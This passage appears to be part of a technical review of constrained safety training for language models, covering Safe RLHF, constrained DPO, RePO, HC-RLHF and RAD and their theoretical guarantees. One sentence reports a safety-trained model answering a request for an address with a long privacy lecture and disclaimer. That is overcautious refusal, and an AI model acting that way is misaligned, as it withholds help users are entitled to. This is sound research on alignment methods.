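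The evaluation was also narrow. It used one seven-billion-parameter model, and Dai and colleagues assembled the prompts themselves from questions written for their 14 harm categories, public datasets and a held-back tenth of their own attack prompts. Every conversation had one question and one answer. They leave longer conversations to future work, but handling those would not be enough for an assistant that uses tools. Its costs arise whenever a tool call takes effect, for example at the third of five bank transfers, whereas Safe RLHF assigns the whole cost at the end of one answer.

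In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to models that also read images. They found the training highly unstable and often could not tell whether the data, the settings or constrained optimization itself was the cause. They added what they call a budget bound to stabilize it, and report gains of 34.2 percent in safety and 34.3 percent in helpfulness.

### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

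Pandit and colleagues drop the moving multiplier altogether. Certifiable Safe RLHF maximizes

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

with a constant $\lambda$, where $d$ is now the limit itself. Unlike the fixed weights in the earlier test, this penalty vanishes once the limit is met, so nothing pushes the model further towards caution. In the three-answer example, with the KL term included, every $\lambda$ above 0.66 leads to the same probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The designer no longer needs the right number, only one that is large enough.

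*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same objective differently, by treating the multiplier as an opponent that picks the worst weight from a bounded set. The opponent takes many steps for each step of the policy. If it finishes its search, it picks the largest allowed weight while the limit is violated and zero while the limit is met, so the result is again the fixed penalty. The language-model test uses a model with only 70 million parameters and measures the training objective rather than harmful answers.

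The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, then the best policy for the penalized objective earns at least as much reward as the best permitted policy and exceeds the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$. This guarantee applies to the expected score of a learned cost model, at the exact optimum of an objective that omits the KL term used in training. It does not cover individual answers or the model that a finite PPO run produces.

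The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the best permitted policy has a non-negative expected reward. Suppose the cost limit is zero and there are two possible answers, one with reward −1 and cost 0, the other with reward 1 and cost 0.15. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires $\lambda = 10$. Always giving the second answer then scores $1 - 10 \times 0.15 = -0.5$, which is higher than the compliant answer's −1, but it violates the limit by 0.15, more than the 0.1 the theorem allows. Doubling the required $\lambda$ fixes the proof.

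In practice, a large penalty can reduce reward. When Pandit and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 30, all the plotted answers, including those to jailbreak prompts (disguised harmful requests), counted as safe, but many lost much of their reward. A penalty larger than necessary would do no harm under exact optimization, so the loss probably comes from the training itself, where each noisy sign of a violation triggers a large correction. For their main model they chose a moderate value by trial, which brings back some of the tuning that the method was meant to avoid.

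People compared the answers of this model with those of its rivals on 1,172 prompts, with ties counted as half a win:

| Certifiable Safe RLHF against | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54% | 59% |
| SACPO | 60% | 52% |
| P-SACPO | 57% | 51% |

The method from Pandit and colleagues is only slightly safer than SACPO and P-SACPO, two preference methods described below. Against P-SACPO, 948 of the 1,172 harmlessness comparisons were ties. The gap with Safe RLHF was far larger on 120 new jailbreak prompts, where the method gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 98. But the cost model used to train the method also judged these answers. Pandit and colleagues replaced both the cost model and the objective, and they leave separating the effects of the two changes to future work.

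### Preference losses without reinforcement learning

PPO is expensive and temperamental, and a second score adds to both problems. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids it by turning the closed-form optimum around. With $\lambda = 0$, solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The Bradley–Terry loss can therefore use the policy's own log-probabilities, and the policy can train directly on a fixed set of human comparisons, without sampling answers or estimating advantages.

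Adding a constraint to DPO requires answers ranked by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, but nobody has ranked them that way. In constrained DPO, Liu and colleagues create these rankings by relabelling existing pairs. They score each pair with a reward model and a cost model, sample a new winner with probabilities based on the combined score, and run DPO on the relabelled pairs. In the example, A beats B with a probability of 73 percent at $\lambda = 0$, 50 percent at 0.66 and 38 percent at 1. After training, they measure the expected cost, adjust $\lambda$ and relabel again.

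They tested the models on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, with five answers to each and a cost limit of zero. "First-round Safe RLHF" is the model Dai and colleagues obtained after one round.

| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |
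| First-round Safe RLHF | 0.39 | −11.64 |

Constrained DPO with $\lambda = 0.4$ has a mean cost just below the limit of zero and earns far more reward than Safe RLHF, whose mean cost is well below the limit. The comparison favors Constrained DPO, though, because it started from Llama 2, while the Safe RLHF model started from the older Alpaca-7B. The costs of Constrained DPO's individual answers also have a standard deviation of 16.70, so a large share of them probably exceed the limit.

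Relabelling still requires a reward model and a cost model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reviews several ways to train fewer models. SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) trains only the language model. It swaps the two answers of a pair whenever the preferred one is unsafe and the other safe, then runs DPO without a multiplier. SACPO (Wachi et al., 2024) trains first for helpfulness and then, with the result as the new reference model, for safety. This is possible because the exponential in the closed form splits into a factor for reward and a factor for cost. In the example, the first stage gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and multiplying these by $\exp(-0.66\,c)$ and rescaling gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. However, the second stage requires knowing the value 0.66 beforehand.

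The primal-dual DPO of Du and colleagues also begins with a model $\pi_r$ trained on helpfulness alone. It then fits the harmlessness comparisons with the loss

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_r(y_h \mid x)}{\pi(y_h \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_r(y_s \mid x)}{\pi(y_s \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $y_h$ is the more harmful answer and $y_s$ the safer one. This is their formula with the original reference model cancelled out, and in this form it is ordinary DPO for safety with $\pi_r$ as the reference, just as in the second stage of SACPO. The real addition is a way to learn $\lambda$: people label fresh answers as safe or unsafe, the algorithm estimates the expected cost from these labels, and the multiplier moves accordingly.

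Because such labels are expensive, the experiments used two substitutes. One version fixed $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it another fixed-weight method. The other, adaptive version started from the model with $\lambda = 2$ and updated the multiplier for less than an hour using a published cost model, which again required loading a third model. All methods started from Alpaca-7B, and the reward and cost models of the Safe RLHF project scored the answers. Both versions scored best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the final Safe RLHF model came first. With $\lambda$ between 2 and 4, the fixed version roughly matched P-SACPO and beat SACPO and SafeDPO, and the adaptive version clearly beat P-SACPO.

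Safe RLHF, the older and more resource-intensive method, still scored higher on the data closest to its own training data, at least when closely related models did the scoring. Du and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between memory and quality. Their fixed version trains on a single graphics processor with 96 GB of memory, which is not enough for Safe RLHF.

### Computing the multiplier once, in advance

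The closed form allows one more shortcut. Inserting the optimal policy into the Lagrangian removes the policy from the problem and leaves a function of the multiplier alone. For a cost limit of zero it is

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\;\mathbb E_x\,\ln\,\mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

In the example, $g$ is 1.31 at $\lambda = 0$, 1.16 at 0.66 and 1.20 at 1. It is lowest at 0.66, the multiplier that the training loop would have found. This minimum of 1.16 equals the constrained policy's expected reward of 1.20 minus its KL divergence of 0.04, so strong duality holds here.

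In 2024, Huang and colleagues introduced one-shot alignment. According to Du and colleagues, it uses an explicit formula to find the best multiplier, then trains the language model once with that value. This avoids alternating between updates to the policy and the multiplier, and so avoids the swings around the constraint limit that alternation causes. The formula needs only the reference model's answers and their scores.

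Estimating $g$ from samples can be hard when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in Safe RLHF, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight in the average by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A few rare answers can then determine the result, and a sample may contain none of them. Du and colleagues object that the theoretical guarantee assumes the optimal policy under the learned cost model really is feasible, which is hard to check. In their tests, their own models with $\lambda$ between 2 and 4 scored better on both sets of prompts than a one-shot model with a multiplier of 3.2.

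## Constraints on the average and constraints on every response

The methods in the previous section mostly limit the average cost. The stricter constraint from which Safe RLHF starts is

$$C_\psi(y,x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ that } \pi_\theta \text{ can produce.}$$

Dai and colleagues relax the constraint on every response because reinforcement learning cannot practically guarantee it. Training uses averages over sampled answers, which provide little information about answers outside the sample. More fundamentally, a language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so every text, including every harmful one, has some chance of appearing. No such model strictly meets the constraint unless something outside the model removes the harmful options.

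Dai and colleagues train on a version that requires an average cost of at most $-d$. They describe the offset $d$ as a way to control the probability of harmful answers, but it does so only loosely. Suppose $d$ is 3, as in their second and third rounds, and costs can go down to −20. A model could then still meet this limit while giving harmful answers with a cost just above zero almost 85 percent of the time, if the rest scored −20.

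### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect safety compensation. In its example, the answer to one prompt has a harm score of −10 and the answer to another has a harm score of +5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. The same can happen among answers to a single prompt, as in the three-answer example, where a model exactly at the limit gave the harmful answer 40 percent of the time.

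The cost model gives each answer a cost $c$, and $\sigma(c)$ is the probability that an annotator would call the answer harmful. This probability is 0.7 percent at a cost of −5, 0.005 percent at −10 and 99.3 percent at +5. Lowering a harmless answer's cost from −5 to −10 therefore prevents almost no harm, yet it allows the costs of other answers to rise by a total of five points without changing the average.

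Training can leave such a mixture because the multiplier falls once the average is below the limit, and the reward then dominates the updates. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, chosen so that its average cost started above, close to or below the limit. In the set that started below the limit, nearly half of the answers were unsafe. They ran each method five times per set and counted the unsafe answers in batches of 128. Near the end of training, the cost model still scored about a third of each batch as unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few answers with their alternative.

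### Counting only the positive costs

The alternative is rectified policy optimization (RePO). It sets negative costs to zero *before* averaging:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb E\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\, C(x,y))\big].$$

In the example, the rectified costs are 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so requiring a zero average restores the original constraint on every response. The fixed penalty of Pandit and colleagues also takes a maximum with zero, but only after averaging, when the −10 has already offset the +5.

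A training step works as follows:

1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The algorithm splits the batch at a cost of zero. Safe answers contribute only their reward to the update. Unsafe ones contribute reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, divided by $1+\lambda$.
3. The algorithm adds a multiple of the average rectified cost to $\lambda$, up to a maximum.

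The penalty $\lambda$ therefore never falls. Peng and colleagues do not call it a Lagrange multiplier, because the usual argument for strong duality needs a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and no policy can push a rectified cost below zero. Their proof that the two problems are equivalent lets $\lambda$ grow without bound, but in the experiments it stopped at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama3.2-3B. At any finite $\lambda$, the best policy still gives harmful answers some probability.

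Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. They used the cost model to evaluate answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and GPT-4o to evaluate answers to 100 of those prompts and to prompts from four other safety datasets.

| Starting model | Method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
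| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF has an average cost almost seven points below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its answers are unsafe. RePO is the safest method for both models, and its mean reward is slightly above the starting model's. SACPO earns far more reward on Llama3.2-3B, but it fails to meet even the limit on average cost.

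It is less clear how much of this comes from rectifying the cost. RePO also multiplies the reward term by 0.1 for Alpaca-7B and by 0.05 for Llama3.2-3B while leaving the cost term at full size, which by itself favours safety. Peng and colleagues list no such scaling in their settings for Safe RLHF, yet they treat the comparison between the two methods as a test of rectification. The prompts also come from safety datasets, so the reward figures don't show whether RePO refuses more harmless requests. When asked for a baseball player's home address, the Alpaca version gives a long lecture on privacy that ends with a disclaimer about machine-learning output.

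### A pessimistic limit and a held-out test

Even a limit on the average is hard to verify, because a model may meet it on the sampled prompts by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method follows the Seldonian framework, in which a learning algorithm's probability of breaking a constraint must be at most a chosen $\delta$, and the algorithm may return no model.

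The method first sets aside $n$ prompts, 4,000 in the main experiments. It trains on the rest under the constraint

$$\hat\mu_C + K\,\hat s_C \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\mu_C$ and $\hat s_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled costs, $\tau$ is the limit, $B$ is the batch size and each $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. The trained model then answers the prompts set aside and passes if

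$$\hat\mu_C + \frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt n}\,\hat s_C \le \tau.$$

If it fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

With $\delta = 0.1$, a standard deviation of 10 and 4,000 test prompts, the test adds a margin of 0.2 to the measured average cost. In training, with batches of 128 answers, the margin is about 5. If the limit is zero, training therefore pushes the average towards about −5, although −0.2 is enough to pass the test. This is close to Safe RLHF with a stricter limit, except that the margin shrinks as the costs become more uniform.

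The theorem bounds the probability that the procedure returns a model whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$. Setting $\delta$ to 0.1 limits that probability to 10% but does not limit the share of harmful answers. A model that scores −10 on half of its answers and +5 on the other half has an average of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The upper bound on its average is −2.35, so it passes a test at zero even though half of its answers score above zero.

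The theorem also assumes that sample means are normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 prompts, and that the mix of prompts is the same in testing and in use. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts that were rare may become common and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. A developer who retrains after a failed test and tests again on the same 4,000 prompts would also lose the guarantee, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

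The cost model is another weakness. Chittepu and colleagues train theirs only on rankings, without safety labels to set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, so an average cost below zero does not necessarily mean that typical answers are safe.

In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B and a limit of zero, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked but not whether the test can stop a bad model. With Llama3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues tried five limits from 0 to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

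HC-RLHF showed no loss of helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF. On 100 prompts, a GPT-4-family judge rated the Llama answers from HC-RLHF more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. A stricter limit alone should not make a model more helpful, so part of the gain may come from HC-RLHF's use of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO.

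### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

An average also hides how bad the worst answers are. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the model's entire cost distribution with the reference model's. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), builds on first-order stochastic dominance. Ideally, the new model's cost exceeds every threshold no more often than the reference model's does. Equivalently, $Q_{\text{new}}(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, where the quantile function $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of answers does not exceed.

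The constraint that RAD actually imposes is weaker:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa.$$

It requires the improvements over the reference model, weighted by $w$, to add up to at least $\kappa$. Uniform weights give every quantile equal influence, while weights on only the top tenth correspond to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst 10 percent of answers.

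Suppose the reference model has four equally likely costs, −4, −1, 2 and 6, and the new model has −20, −1, 2 and 10. The average falls from 0.75 to −2.25, but the worst answer's cost rises from 6 to 10, so dominance fails. With uniform weights, the left side of the constraint is still 16/4 = 4, because taking the maximum with zero discards the deterioration. Chittepu and colleagues' result guarantees that the weighted risk falls by $\kappa$ minus any deterioration, here 4 − 1 = 3, and by the full $\kappa$ only if no quantile gets worse. They expect deteriorations to fade as training converges, but the constraint doesn't enforce this. If all the weight were on the worst quarter, the left side would be zero and the new model would fail the constraint.

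During training, RAD samples answers, sorts their costs into quantiles and compares them with the reference model's quantiles. The gradient comes from a smoothed form of optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. A Lagrange multiplier balances reward against the constraint.

Chittepu and colleagues tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds each. They set $\kappa$ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a matching cost limit of −10. The table shows four of the weightings. The last two columns show how each compared with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged harmlessness.

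| Method | Safe answers on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, uniform weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |

Uniform weights bring no gain over Safe RLHF. The exponential version, which weights the highest costs about 20 times as heavily as the lowest, gives safe answers more often than Safe RLHF, with about the same reward. The CVaR version is safer still but less helpful. Its average cost is higher than that of Safe RLHF, but the cost of its worst tenth of responses is lower, which is the trade-off its weights are designed to produce. The HarmBench rates vary by several points between seeds, so the smaller differences in them mean little.

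RAD's comparison pools the answers to all prompts. If the reference model scores −10 on one prompt and +5 on another, and the new model swaps the two scores, the distribution stays the same. A prompt that used to get a safe answer can therefore get a harmful one even under full dominance. One advantage over a fixed limit is that the constraint itself doesn't need a correct zero point, because adding a constant to every cost shifts both distributions equally.

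### Samples and scores

Of these methods, only RePO aims to constrain every response, and it can penalize only the responses it samples. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in about 1.3 percent of batches of 128 and adds nothing to the penalty in the rest. Testing can also miss rare harmful responses. If a sample of 4,000 responses includes no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.075 percent at 95 percent confidence, or 750 harmful responses a day for a service that gives a million.

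That estimate holds only for prompts like the tested ones. GPT-4o judged 94 percent of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's answers safe on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but only 49 percent on PhysicalSafety. PhysicalSafety contains requests for dangerous everyday advice, such as why someone should hold soda in their mouth for an hour to remove plaque. Peng and colleagues did not use the cost model on the four outside datasets because they doubted its accuracy there.

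When the cost model is wrong, the stricter constraint on every response can protect less than a constraint on the average. Suppose the model scores a harmful answer −1 and other answers to the same prompt −10. Under Safe RLHF, training still makes the harmful answer less likely, as long as the multiplier is not close to zero, because the answer's cost score is higher than expected. RePO treats the answer as safe and trains on its reward alone. Methods that enforce a limit during generation can check the actual answer before anyone reads it, but they also depend on a learned score.

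## Which guarantees of constrained decision theory survive in language-model training

Safe RLHF reports experiments but no theorem about its final model. Several later methods have theorems, mostly adapted from older results about CMDPs. A theorem covers a trained language model only if all its assumptions hold for that model. Some assumptions hold almost automatically, but others fail by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

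### Text generation as a decision problem

Unlike in most CMDPs, the agent does not have to learn the transitions at the token level. But a single cost at the end is not enough to identify which of 200 tokens made the answer harmful.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, avoid this difficulty by treating the complete response as one action. The expected cost

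$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb E_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)$$

is then linear in the policy's probabilities, which matters for strong duality.

In exchange, the set of actions becomes enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ answers of 200 tokens. The set is still finite, as the theorems require, but some of their constants depend on its size. For example, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least $p_{\min} > 0$. Ordinary language models satisfy this, but since the probabilities add up to 1, $p_{\min}$ cannot exceed about $10^{-940}$.

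### Why strong duality holds over all policies

Latham and Moharrami derive strong duality, which means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. They assume a concave objective, a linear constraint and Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy with an expected cost strictly below the limit.

Let $F(\pi)$ be the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, let the cost limit be zero, and let $p^*$ be the highest $F$ that any permitted policy reaches. Each policy corresponds to a point on a graph with expected cost on the horizontal axis and $F$ on the vertical axis.

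1. Blend two policies by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. The blend is again a policy. Its cost is exactly the weighted average of the two costs, and its $F$ is at least the weighted average of the two values, because the KL divergence is convex.
2. The points that some policy matches or beats, with no higher cost and no lower $F$, therefore form a convex region.
3. The point $(0, p^*)$ lies on the edge of this region. Through any edge point of a convex region one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole region on one side.
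4. By Slater's condition, the region extends to the left of the vertical axis, so the line cannot be vertical. It has a finite slope $\lambda^* \ge 0$, and every policy satisfies $F(\pi) \le p^* + \lambda^* J_C(\pi)$.
5. Hence no policy scores above $p^*$ on the Lagrangian $F(\pi) - \lambda^* J_C(\pi)$. The best permitted policy scores at least $p^*$, so the two best values are equal.

Applied to a policy with cost $-\rho$, the inequality in step 4 also limits the multiplier:

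$$\lambda^* \le \frac{p^* - F(\pi)}{\rho}.$$

In the earlier three-answer example, the reference model has a cost of −0.17 and $F = 1.00$, while $p^*$ is 1.16. The bound on the multiplier is therefore about 0.94, and its true value is 0.66.

Slater's condition is plausible for an average cost because, as Du and colleagues point out, a model could refuse to answer harmful questions. Latham and Moharrami offer a test that takes the policy that always picks the response with the best estimated constraint score, then subtracts the possible estimation error from that policy's average score. If the result still clears the threshold, the condition holds. By contrast, RePO's rectified costs can never satisfy the condition.

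Strong duality also makes the multiplier easy to find. Huang and colleagues, in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), prove that the dual function is convex. Latham and Moharrami calculate its curvature, which shows how fast the optimal policy's cost falls as the multiplier rises:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,J_C(\pi_\lambda) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\;\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\lambda}\big[c(x,y)\big].$$

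In the three-answer example, the variance at the solution is 0.7, so raising $\lambda$ by 0.1 lowers the expected cost by about 0.07. Because a variance is never negative, increasing $\lambda$ never raises the expected cost, so bisection is enough to find the right value.

Problems with several steps need a different argument, because the policy's probabilities multiply along a run and the expected cost is no longer linear in them. The cost is linear in the discounted frequencies of state-action pairs, and the set of achievable frequencies is convex. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) relies on a 2019 theorem by Paternain and colleagues for strong duality in this case.

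### Neural networks do not form a convex set

Step 1 of the proof blends the probabilities of two policies. A neural network of fixed size usually cannot reproduce such a blend exactly, so the proof fails for the set of policies the network can represent.

Ignoring the KL term, suppose that training can produce only two models, a bold one with reward 2 and cost 1, and a cautious one with reward 0 and cost −1. An equal blend would have reward 1 and cost 0. The Lagrangian is $2 - \lambda$ for the bold model and $\lambda$ for the cautious one, so the dual value is 1, at $\lambda = 1$. But if cost can't exceed 0, only the cautious model is permitted, and its reward is 0. The duality gap is therefore 1, and no multiplier closes it. As $\lambda$ rises past 1, training switches from favouring the bold model to favouring the cautious one.

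Real networks have many models in between, and the KL term makes the ideal policy for each multiplier unique. If a network can imitate the ideal policy at $\lambda^*$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon_F$ in $F$ and $\varepsilon_C$ in cost, then it contains a model that loses at most $\varepsilon_F$ in $F$ and exceeds the cost limit by at most $\varepsilon_C$. Nobody knows how large these errors are for a given language model, and training may not find a good model even if one exists.

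According to Du and colleagues, Zhang and others extended the one-shot method to several rounds in 2025 and focused on the gap caused by the limits of the network. Du and colleagues leave this case to future work because the problem may stop being convex.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explicitly account for the limits of the network. Their bound on the lost reward contains a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ measures how badly the policy class approximates the advantages it needs. More data and training do not reduce this term. With a single constraint, the coefficient of $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ is at least $13/(1-\gamma)$, so even a small approximation error makes the bound weak.

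### The average model and the last model

Even in the convex case, many theorems apply to the average of all the models that training passes through, while a developer deploys one model. The two can differ, as a small game shows. One player controls $x$ and tries to make $xy$ large, and the other controls $y$ and tries to make it small. The solution is $(0,0)$. If both players take gradient steps at the same time, they circle the solution and drift outward, because each responds to the other's previous position. Starting at distance 1, they are at distance 1.65 after 10,000 steps of size 0.01, but the average of all their positions is within 0.03 of zero in each coordinate. The policy and the multiplier can circle in the same way.

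The theorem of Du and colleagues therefore covers a policy drawn at random from all $K$ rounds of training. One could implement this policy by storing every model and choosing one at random for each conversation, which takes 14 gigabytes per round for a model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each. The theorem would also permit nine models with a cost of −1 and a tenth with a cost of +8, since their average is −0.1.

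Averaging the weights instead seems an obvious shortcut. Pandit and colleagues state that this is impossible for a large model, without giving the reason, which is that a network's output is not linear in its weights. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x.$$

Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the function. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the output is zero for every $x$. Checkpoints from one training run are usually much more alike than these two networks, and averaging them can work in practice, but the theorems do not cover the averaged model.

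Li and colleagues instead prove that the last model converges under optimistic updates. In each round, the algorithm predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the prediction to correct the actual update. The practical version updates the multiplier with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ instead of the current gradient $g_t$. If the measured violation has dropped from 2 to 1.5, the update uses 1, which reduces the overshoot.

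When the algorithm can choose any policy and compute all expectations exactly, the distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor $\rho < 1$ per round. This distance combines the KL divergence between policies with the squared error in the multiplier. The result requires Slater's condition, bounded rewards and the minimum probability $p_{\min}$ mentioned above. For neural networks, the theorem also assumes smoothness and a small error in every update, and it guarantees only that the last model comes within some distance of the solution. If $\rho$ were 0.99, the error term for each round would be multiplied by 200 in that distance.

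That second result measures distance from the best policy the network can represent, so it doesn't account for the parametrization gap. It also assumes that a saddle point exists, meaning a pair of policy and multiplier that neither update would change. Slater's condition alone doesn't guarantee one in a non-convex class. In the two-model example, the condition holds because the cautious model's cost is well below the limit, but there is no saddle point.

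The experiments support a narrower claim. Li and colleagues show that ordinary updates diverge on a problem with one prompt and two answers when the policy and multiplier both use a step size of 0.6. A linear approximation around the solution indicates that simultaneous updates spiral outwards on this problem only above a step size of about 0.24, so smaller steps would have prevented the divergence. For the test on Alpaca-7B, they deliberately chose steps large enough to destabilize ordinary training, including 0.5 for the multiplier, compared with 0.04 in later rounds of Safe RLHF. With these steps, the optimistic version reached higher reward and safety scores than ordinary training. It used PPO and corrected only the multiplier's gradient, whereas the algorithm in the proof also predicts the policy.

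### Estimated scores and the data behind them

So far the reward and cost functions were exact, but in practice both are estimates. Up to constants and logarithms, Du and colleagues bound the excess over the cost limit by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K} + \frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt M} + \text{coverage error},$$

where $K$ is the number of training rounds, $N$ the number of answers sampled in each round to measure the cost, and $M$ the number of people who label each of them. The labels become a cost through the inverse of the sigmoid function. If 73 percent of people call an answer unsafe, its estimated cost is about 1. If all ten of ten people call it safe, the formula gives minus infinity, so $M$ has to be large.

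The coverage error depends on which answers appear in the comparisons. For a given answer, it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons that include it. The theorem requires good coverage of the answers given by the best permitted policy and by every model produced during training, which nobody can know in advance. It also multiplies the coverage error by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores, because comparisons between answers with very different scores carry little information about the size of the difference. With a score gap of 10, only about one annotator in 22,000 would pick the lower-scoring answer.

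Another factor in the same bound is the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs. For answers of 200 tokens, this square root is at least $10^{470}$. The theorem correctly describes what happens as data grow without limit, but the bound is too large to be useful for any real dataset. Du and colleagues also analyse an online version that collects new comparisons and rewards the model for exploring poorly covered answers. This removes the coverage error, but the bound becomes small only when there are more training rounds than possible prompt–response pairs.

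Latham and Moharrami avoid counting answers by assuming that the true scores are linear in a fixed set of $d$ features, such as the output of a frozen text encoder. If the constraint score is off by at most $\varepsilon_2$ on every response, their algorithm's last policy violates the true limit by at most $\varepsilon_2$ plus an optimization error that falls as $1/T$ over $T$ steps. A cautious variant tightens the limit by $\varepsilon_2$ and searches for the multiplier by bisection. With high probability, the policy it returns meets the true limit. If the tightened limit may be unattainable, it stops without returning a policy.

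The analysis also shows that constraint labels become more valuable than reward labels as the dataset grows. Quadrupling the number of comparisons cuts the loss from reward errors to about a quarter, but the loss from constraint-score errors only to about half. A small reward error causes little loss near the optimum because moving a short distance from a maximum hardly changes the value, whereas a small constraint error shifts the boundary.

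Limiting the error on every response is a far stronger requirement than good accuracy on a test set, and it would rule out the misjudged answers that over-optimization exploits. Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that more data may not remove the error if the linear form is wrong. They also acknowledge that their confidence bound doesn't automatically extend to neural reward models trained end to end.

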